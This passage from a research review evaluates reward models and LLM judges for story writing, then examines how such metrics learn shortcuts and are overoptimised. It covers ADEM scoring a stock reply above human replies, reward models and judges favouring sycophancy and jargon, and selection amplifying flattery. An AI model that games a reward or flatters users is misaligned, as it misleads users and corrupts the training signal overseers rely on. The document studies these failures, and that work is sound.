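| StoryReward-Llama (8 billion parameters) | Discriminative, trained on stories | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | LLM judge | 53.5% |
| ArmoRM | General reward model | 49.7% |
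| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | General reward model | 32.7% |
| WQRM | Reward model for writing quality | 24.0% |
| InternLM2-20B | General reward model | 21.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | General reward model | 18.7% |
| QRM | General reward model | 14.9% |

Four of the eight existing reward models that Xia and colleagues tested scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing. WQRM's 24.0% is within the margin of error of about 2.5 points, but QRM's 14.9% is far outside it, so QRM must reward something that the chosen stories lack. Training on pairs built partly from human stories helped a great deal. Qwen3-8B, the model from which StoryReward-Qwen was trained, scored 53.5% when prompted. The commercial judges date from 2024 and 2025, and several newer generations of models have since come out.

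How much the 75.0% means depends on where the labels came from. The items fall into three groups:

- In 394 items, models wrote all four stories and four LLM judges broadly agreed on the ranking. Human annotators then checked the judges' combined ranking. If they couldn't decide, it stood.
- In 230 items, models also wrote all the stories but the judges disagreed, so people did the ranking.
- In 509 items, one story came from the WritingPrompts forum. Xia and colleagues assumed that it was the best of the four and asked annotators only to confirm this.

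The LLM judges thus strongly influenced about a third of the labels. Asking people whether a ranking was right, instead of asking them to produce one, saved about 30% of the annotation time, but people are also more likely to accept a ranking they are shown than to produce the same one themselves.

The third group raises more doubts. It began with 600 items, and Xia and colleagues dropped the 91 that annotators marked as "unsure". That leaves exactly 509, so it seems that the annotators never judged a model's story better than the human one. Amateur forum stories vary a lot, and lay readers' preferences between human and machine prose have been mixed in other experiments, so how the question was put probably contributed to the 509 to 0 result.

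Recognising human writing, the skill that adversarial evaluation measures, also helps on these items. An evaluator with only this skill would get all 509 right, or 45% of the benchmark. With random guesses on the rest, it would score about 59%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro. WQRM and the general reward models in the bottom half of the table must have lacked this skill or had it in a form that didn't make them prefer the human story. The first reward model that Xia and colleagues built also seems to have lacked it, even though it was trained on human stories against machine ones.

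Most existing reward models did much worse on items that included a human story than on items where all four stories were machine-written. Xia and colleagues infer that reward models tend to favour machine writing, and worry that this will steer story generators away from human storytelling. StoryReward did better on the items with a human story but was less impressive on the rest.

StoryAlign also shows how much accuracy depends on the mix of items. It tested an existing method in which a language model rates each story separately. The method picked the right story in 94% of the items with only model-written stories and 54% of the items with a human story. Weighted by group size, its overall accuracy was about 76%, slightly higher than StoryReward-Qwen's 75.0%. The 94% may be too high because LLM ratings helped decide which of those stories counted as best. The 54% could be too low if some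 of the human stories weren't actually the best.

Best-of-n selection is closer to how developers would use these models. Xia and colleagues had a Llama model write 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts. Two annotators ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The researchers then compared the stories that different reward models picked. StoryReward's pick was ranked below the other model's in fewer than 30% of cases.

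This is good evidence that StoryReward picks better stories than its rivals. It doesn't show how good the picks are, because the rivals included reward models that do little better than chance on stories. A developer would learn more from the share of prompts on which StoryReward's pick beats a random one of the 16. For the LitBench reward model, the equivalent figure was only about 53% by the earlier estimate.

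### Learning from editors

Forum readers and annotators usually judge a text as a whole, so a reward model trained on their judgments has to infer what they liked about it. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used edits instead. Their training data, LAMP, has 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers then improved, with a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after. The two versions share their content and most of their wording, so they differ mainly in what the editor thought needed fixing, such as clichés, purple prose or needless explanation. Changing a single fact in an image caption creates a similar pair, except that the edit makes the text worse rather than better.

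Chakrabarty and colleagues trained Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRMs) using 1,000 of these paragraphs. One version uses ModernBERT, an updated BERT, and learns to predict the editors' score for a single paragraph, to choose between two paragraphs, or both. Others use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, some with explanations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in the style of two professional writers.

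To test them, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark. Guessing scores 50%.

| Dataset | Who wrote the texts | Who judged them | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena | Models | Website users | 1,959 |
| LAMP test set | Models, some with expert edits | Experts | 1,206 |
| Synthetic Mirror | People and models | Experts | 1,120 |
| Style Mimic | People | Experts | 300 |
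| Art or Artifice | People and models | Experts | 144 |

The best WQRM was 74% accurate. The accuracy of prompted judges, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, ranged from slightly below 50% to a few points above it. They did worst when one text was written by a human and the other by a machine. In one example, a language model rated its own paragraph about a restaurant dinner above one by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, and described its own version as more streamlined and as having more emotional depth.

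A score of 74% after training on 1,000 edited paragraphs is impressive, given that LitBench used more than 40,000 pairs to reach 78%. But the two scores come from different tests, and about a quarter of the Writing Quality Benchmark comes from the same collection as the training data.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the WQRM on new text. A language model produced several edited versions of a draft, the WQRM scored them, and nine experienced writers judged samples of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. The writers preferred the version with the higher score in 66% of cases, and in 72.2% when the two scores differed by more than a point. Since agreement was higher when the gap was larger, a developer could rely on the WQRM for clear differences and have a person judge close cases.

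### Newer judges on the same pairs

The low scores of LLM judges on WritingPreferenceBench came from models that are now old. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) update these results in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, came out in June 2026 and reuses 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs. Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order of the texts reversed the second time, and its accuracy is the average of the two runs.

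Showing both orders reveals how often a judge picks a text merely because of its position. When a judge changes its mind after the swap, it is right once and wrong once, so the pair contributes exactly 50%. If a is the overall accuracy and i the share of pairs on which the judge is inconsistent, its accuracy on the other pairs is roughly

c = (a − 0.5i) / (1 − i)

The last column of the table follows from this formula.

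| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs where the order decided the verdict | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 62% | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 55% |

With 263 pairs, the margin of error on overall accuracy is about six points, too large to distinguish most of these judges. They average 57.8% when runs with written scoring criteria are included, not much higher than the 2025 judges' 53.9%. GPT-5.2 was no better than guessing without criteria but reached 57% with them. Criteria made almost no difference for the other judges. Similar guidance raised accuracy considerably on research reports, which suggests that a lack of instructions isn't what makes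 creative writing hard to judge.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose by position in most pairs, but it was right about 72% of the time in the remaining 100 or so. Those pairs are probably the easier ones, and the margin of error is about nine points. Still, the result suggests that developers should show a judge each pair in both orders and discard the verdicts that change, rather than reject the judge because of its average accuracy.

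### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

EnGRICH, from October 2026, is a method for training generative reward models that tries to fix the problem of right verdicts with bad reasons. Li and colleagues used 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with a critique by a human annotator. From the human critiques, one model learns to list between one and five key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second model checks the reward model's critique against the list. If the critique gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its quality is

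q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose there are four key points, and the critique gets two right, omits one and misstates one. Then q is 4/(4 + 1 + 2), or 0.57. A reward model that gives the wrong verdict earns 0, regardless of its critique. With the right verdict it earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to q, so a lucky guess still earns a reward, but a smaller one than a well-founded answer. The reward model needs the key points only during training.

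Two of the seven test sets, LitBench and the 1,959 LM Arena pairs from the Writing Quality Benchmark, consist of creative writing or general writing preferences. The last four rows of the table use the same base model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters.

| Reward model | LitBench | LM Arena pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 69.8% | 59.1% |
| RM-R1-14B | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 67.0% | 59.6% |
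| Gemma 3, reinforcement learning on verdicts only | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 3, direct preference optimisation | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3, full EnGRICH method | 69.6% | 65.2% |

Direct preference optimisation is a simpler method that trains a model to make preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely, without reinforcement learning. EnGRICH scored about 3.5 points higher than this method on the LM Arena pairs but only 0.3 points higher on LitBench, which is well within the margin of error. The human critiques came from a collection about general assistance, code, science and multilingual conversation, so they may be of little use for judging stories.

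The critiques themselves did improve. On a test set with human critiques, GPT-5.5 judged that 17.1% of the reward model's correct verdicts had unreliable reasons, compared with 25.8% without the bonus for critique quality. The improvement matters if somebody will read the critique, for example to revise a story, even when accuracy hardly changes.

The 69.6% is also well below the 78% that LitBench reports, probably because of the training data. Only 6,000 of the 60,000 pairs in EnGRICH came from LitBench, whereas Fein and colleagues trained only on LitBench, which is drawn from one forum's votes. On the LM Arena pairs, EnGRICH did better, scoring 65.2% against 53.75% for the LitBench reward model.

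### Does it help to write out the reasoning?

The evidence on whether written reasoning helps seems contradictory. A reward model that reasons before giving its verdict did best on WritingPreferenceBench, but LLM judges with special reasoning abilities did no better there than the other judges. On LitBench, reasoning lowered a generative reward model's accuracy by about 6 points. On LongJudgeBench, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on creative writing by 2 or 3 points, which could easily be chance.

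The way in which a model learns to reason probably explains much of this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares several methods on stories. The labels come from a large generative reward model, which agrees with LitBench's votes on 79% of held-out pairs. A small model with 4 billion parameters matched the large model's labels 60.0% of the time before any training. The results after training were:

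- 60.7% with a method called STaR, which has a model learn from its own successful reasoning;
- 64.7% when the small model imitated the reasoning of a larger model, Qwen3-32B;
- 83.2% with reinforcement learning, which let it find its own way of reasoning and rewarded the outcome.

Imitation helped little here, and it also did not help the LitBench model trained on GPT-4.1's explanations. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning were more accurate than answer-only models at every size tested. But the answer-only models were trained with ordinary supervised learning, so some of the advantage could come from the training method rather than the reasoning.

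The 83.2% measures agreement with another model, not with readers. If the small model's disagreements with the large one were unrelated to the large one's disagreements with the votes, and the stories were similar, the small model would match the votes in about

0.79 × 0.832 + 0.21 × 0.168 = 0.69

or 69% of pairs. That is respectable for a model of its size but no better than UltraRM-13B, which writes no reasoning at all.

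A fair comparison of the two designs requires the same base model and training pairs. *RRC* (2026) makes one with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and finds that the generative version is much better at ranking responses. But most of the advantage disappears when the two versions supply scores for reinforcement learning. A generative reward model learns to name a winner. To get a score from it, developers use the probability it assigns to the winning label, but its training doesn't make that probability a good measure of how much better one text is. On LitBench, the two designs tied when the generative model gave only a verdict. Together, these results favour generative models for choosing between two texts, but by far less than the 29 points that WritingPreferenceBench's headline implies.

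### The same evaluator on different tests

Comparing one evaluator's scores on two tests is the simplest way to see why published results conflict, because it removes differences between the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Test | Source of the labels | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | LitBench | Forum votes | 50% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | WritingPreferenceBench, English | Trained annotators | 50% | 49% |
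| WQRM | Writing Quality Benchmark | Experts and website users | 50% | 74% |
| WQRM | StoryRMB | Annotators and LLM judges | 25% | 24% |

DeepSeek-R1 had no special training for either test, so its training data can't explain the 22-point gap. The prompts may explain part of it, because Fein and colleagues chose the one that worked best for each family of models, while Ying and colleagues used the same prompt for all. The texts also differ, since LitBench pairs human stories that vary widely in quality, while WritingPreferenceBench pairs machine-written texts that have all passed a screening.

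The most important difference is probably in the labels. Forum readers vote for what entertains them, while WritingPreferenceBench's annotators followed a guide that told them to reward originality and mark down anything predictable, even in product manuals and meeting minutes. A judge could predict what most readers enjoy and still fail to predict which set of minutes an annotator found more creative. Neither kind of label is wrong, so a developer has to decide whose preferences matter.

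WQRM's results illustrate the effect of training data. It learned from paragraphs of 150 to 400 words and editors' improvements to them. The stories in StoryRMB are roughly ten times as long, and one may be better than another because of its plot or characters, which an editor can't change much by polishing a paragraph. WQRM might still be the right tool for checking a story's prose one paragraph at a time.

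Benchmarks that combine several kinds of writing help with this problem only if they report the parts separately. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks cover too few types of requirement, and introduce one with five categories of writing task and seven types of requirement. EnGRICH's results show how a single figure can mislead. The column that Li and colleagues label "WQ" contains only the LM Arena part of the Writing Quality Benchmark, which website users labeled. Its 65.2% makes the newer method look worse than WQRM, which scored 74%, but the 74% also covers 2,770 pairs that experts judged.

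## What shortcuts do these metrics learn, and what happens when text is optimised against them?

A metric can agree with people on a benchmark and still rely on a shortcut, such as the Smart Reply classifier's preference for long replies, because the feature it relies on often accompanies quality in the benchmark's texts too. The shortcut becomes visible when someone alters a text to change one without the other.

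### Word changes that ADEM missed

Sai and colleagues tested ADEM, a dialogue metric that predicts a rating from 1 to 5. They took Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average, altered them with simple programs and scored them again with ADEM.

| Reply | Average ADEM score | Scored above the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47% |
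| Nouns only | 2.73 | 51% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

Reversing a reply usually ruins it, but ADEM scored the reversed version higher about half the time. The most important result for optimisation is that a chatbot that answered every message with "fantastic! how are you?" would get a higher average score than the people who wrote the original replies.

ADEM's formula helps explain this. Once the conversation and the reference are fixed, the score is a linear function of the list of numbers that represents the reply. The score always rises in one direction, so a reply that lies far along it scores well whether or not it makes sense. Sai and colleagues searched about 470,000 customer-service tweets for the highest-scoring reply to each message, and the average score rose to 3.93. People rated the replies that ADEM scored highest at 1.9 on average. ADEM failed by scoring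 such tweets well above real replies. The low human ratings were to be expected, since few customer-service tweets could have fitted these conversations.

Lowe and colleagues had seen a related weakness when they built ADEM. When they left one dialogue system's replies out of the training data, ADEM's rank correlation with human ratings of those replies was only 0.03. When they left out another system's replies instead, it was 0.19. This is a serious problem for a metric that developers optimise against, because optimisation produces new kinds of text.

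### Pairs that differ in one feature

Current reward models are far larger than ADEM, but they also learn shortcuts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

To isolate a feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add, say, jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any other traces of rewriting should appear in both. They made pairs for 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair.

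The four reward models tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. The models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, so the disagreement rate for lists was only about 15%. Three LLM judges, all now several generations old, chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

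Part of the explanation lies in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. Suppose that a Bradley–Terry model learned this tendency exactly, and that two texts are equal in every other respect. The difference between their scores is then

ln(0.544 / 0.456) = 0.18

The model still correctly predicts that people will choose the jargon only 54.4% of the time, but anyone who keeps the higher-scoring text will pick the jargon every time. The disagreement rates also ignore the size of the lead, counting 0.18 the same as 5. A weak association in the training data can therefore decide every close comparison.

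Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs, made by taking pairs in which neither response had the feature and adding it to the rejected one. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall scores on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell for vagueness (by 22.8 points), jargon (17.1) and length (3.4), but rose for lists (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4%). The feature is always in the worse text in the extra pairs, so training on them teaches a reward model to avoid it even where the model's preference was no stronger than people's.

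### Reward models that overrate particular systems

Many small shortcuts can together make a metric favour one language model's style. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score many language models' answers to 805 questions. Average scores generally rose with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small Google model with further training on preferences, sometimes scored above models that people liked much better. The overrated models had all had this kind of training, so they may have learned the features that reward models overrate.

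The correction starts from the Arena ratings, which imply how often one model should beat another. For example, a model rated 100 points below the reference model should win 36% of comparisons. If a reward model predicts more wins than that, Zhu and colleagues subtract a constant from the scores of all that model's answers until its average predicted win rate matches. They then use the corrected scores to relabel pairs of answers to 20,000 prompts, and train the reward model on the relabelled pairs.

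The average score on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose by 0.5 to 1.6 points for four of the five reward models and fell by 0.3 for the fifth, which had shown little favouritism to begin with. The gain over training on the same answers without the correction was 0 to 1.5 points. The method assumes that all of a model's answers are overrated by the same amount. Subtracting the same amount from each answer's score can't change their order, so the correction doesn't directly help with best-of-n selection.

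### How selection amplifies a shortcut

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive exactly how best-of-n selection changes the share of texts with some feature. Let g be 1 for a text with the feature and 0 otherwise, and let u be the share of the language model's texts that score no higher than this one. The change in the feature's share is

n × Cov(g, u^(n−1))

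where Cov is the covariance over the model's ordinary output. For n = 16, the factor u^(n−1) is 0.21 for a text at the 90th percentile and 0.00003 for one in the middle. What counts is therefore how common the feature is among the highest-scoring texts.

For example, suppose that 10% of a model's replies flatter the user, but 30% of the top-scoring tenth do. If the flattering replies are spread evenly within the top tenth and within the rest, selection has the following effect:

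| n | Chance that the kept reply is from the top tenth | Share of kept replies that flatter | Largest shift in the distribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 81% | 26% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 30% | 3.2 |

The last column measures how far selection moves the output away from what the model would ordinarily write. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the texts that selection keeps, of the logarithm of how much likelier selection made them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A text at quantile u becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of this over the kept texts gives

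KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of n texts can't make any text more than n times as likely, so the test in which StoryReward picked the best of 16 stories is fairly mild optimisation. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula for divergence gives an upper bound rather than an exact value. For instance, if a model always wrote the same reply, selection would change nothing and the true divergence would be zero.

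Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to produce high-scoring text, has no such limit. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for it, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. Under strong optimisation, a feature that lowers the average score can still become more common if a few texts with it score extremely high. Comparing average scores with and without the feature would not reveal this danger.

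### Quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as text is optimised against a reward model. They needed far more judgements than they could practically collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to label the better text in each pair and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised text against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

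The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

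For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak is at n = 64, the formula gives 94% of the maximum gain at n = 16, and the gain disappears only at an n of about 890,000. Stopping best-of-n early therefore loses little, and overshooting moderately isn't disastrous. A collapse is more likely with reinforcement learning, which can move much further from the original model.

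Random error in the small model can't explain the fall by itself. If its score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, expected quality rises with the score, though by a smaller amount. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimised texts lie outside the range of the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training pairs, but stop being better past some length that none of those answers reached.

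*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well when quality was measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

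More recent work adds the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that with M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Further optimisation can still help until K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, the data can't support more improvement, and a developer risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so twice as many comparisons justify roughly twice as large an n. The gain grows very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

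Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and values of n up to 8,192. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. A gain proportional to M explained only 57%, so returns clearly diminish sharply. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. But real annotators also make systematic errors, which neither this experiment nor the 2022 one includes, because a model supplied the labels in both.

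### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Penalising length can make a model more confident and less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length while training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. Average length was 204 tokens without the penalty and 170 with the largest one. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

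Their explanation is that features such as length and confidence are correlated, so suppressing one shifts the optimisation pressure to the other. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the damage, but not that it did so only through overconfidence. Shorter answers may also have given the model too few words to work out the facts.

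Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of texts can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every text is known. The same corrected reward model can succeed with one language model and fail with another, because the two models ordinarily write different texts and optimisation therefore changes their writing in different ways. For the same reason, the length balancing in LitBench can't show what would happen if a story generator were trained against the metric.

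Pooling responses to different prompts can hide a length bias that remains after correction. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled the responses to all prompts, one published correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models favoured shorter text after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Best-of-n selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one to check.

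Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend optimising text against the corrected reward model, starting from at least two different language models, and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. These tests can only rule out shifts to features that someone thought to measure.

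### Training a story generator

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is especially relevant to writing because people judged the final texts. The researchers, at Alibaba, trained reward models partly on more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. On a separate 500 pairs, the best generative reward model agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the best discriminative model and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted to act as a judge.

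They then used reinforcement learning to train a story generator with 72 billion parameters. For each prompt, the generator wrote a group of stories. The generative reward model compared each one with a randomly chosen story from the group, and the reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Human annotators compared the results on 300 new prompts:

| Opponent of the generator trained with the generative reward model | Won | Tied | Lost |
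|---|---|---|---|
| The generator before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Standard training with the discriminative reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The first row is good evidence that a metric can be wrong about nearly a third of pairs and still improve a story generator. But it comes from a single stopping point, so it doesn't show whether quality had peaked or how much more training would have been safe.

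The second row overstates the advantage of the generative reward model, because the winning system also used a modified training procedure that gives more weight to wrong answers made with high confidence and right answers made with low confidence. When both systems used that procedure, the generative version won 62.7% of comparisons, give or take about 5.5 points.

Li and colleagues credit the explicit reasoning, but the discriminative reward model's 54.1% is barely distinguishable from guessing on 500 pairs, so they are mostly comparing a working metric with one that hardly works. The choice between the two designs might matter much less on LitBench, where both reached 78%.

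### Retraining and combining metrics

The usual reply is that developers can update the metric as they optimise, by collecting new preferences on the latest outputs and retraining the reward model before continuing. The new preference pairs include texts that the old model scored too highly, much like the negative examples built by attack-and-retrain methods.

Gao and colleagues' formula suggests how much this could help. If k rounds of reinforcement learning each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the final gain is

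R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds adds βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. It doesn't reduce the part of the problem that comes from random error, which α represents.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Under heavy optimisation, the gold score fell below zero with a single round but stayed positive with retraining, although the gains faded after about three rounds and a little over-optimisation remained. Training on the preferences from all rounds worked best. Some of that advantage comes from having more data, but using only the newest preferences also did much better than a single round, so fresh examples themselves help.

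Wolf and colleagues found that once a language model had gone wrong, continuing to train it with a retrained reward model often failed to fix it. Restarting from the original language model each round was safer, but it discarded earlier progress.

The evidence for combining metrics is weaker. Averaging the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one when each had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest came close to the best method by the fourth round. These models are tiny by current standards, so larger ones might benefit more. But averaging can only cancel mistakes that the models don't share. The four reward models in the single-feature tests were all trained on the same preference data, and averaging their scores would leave any shared bias towards jargon intact.
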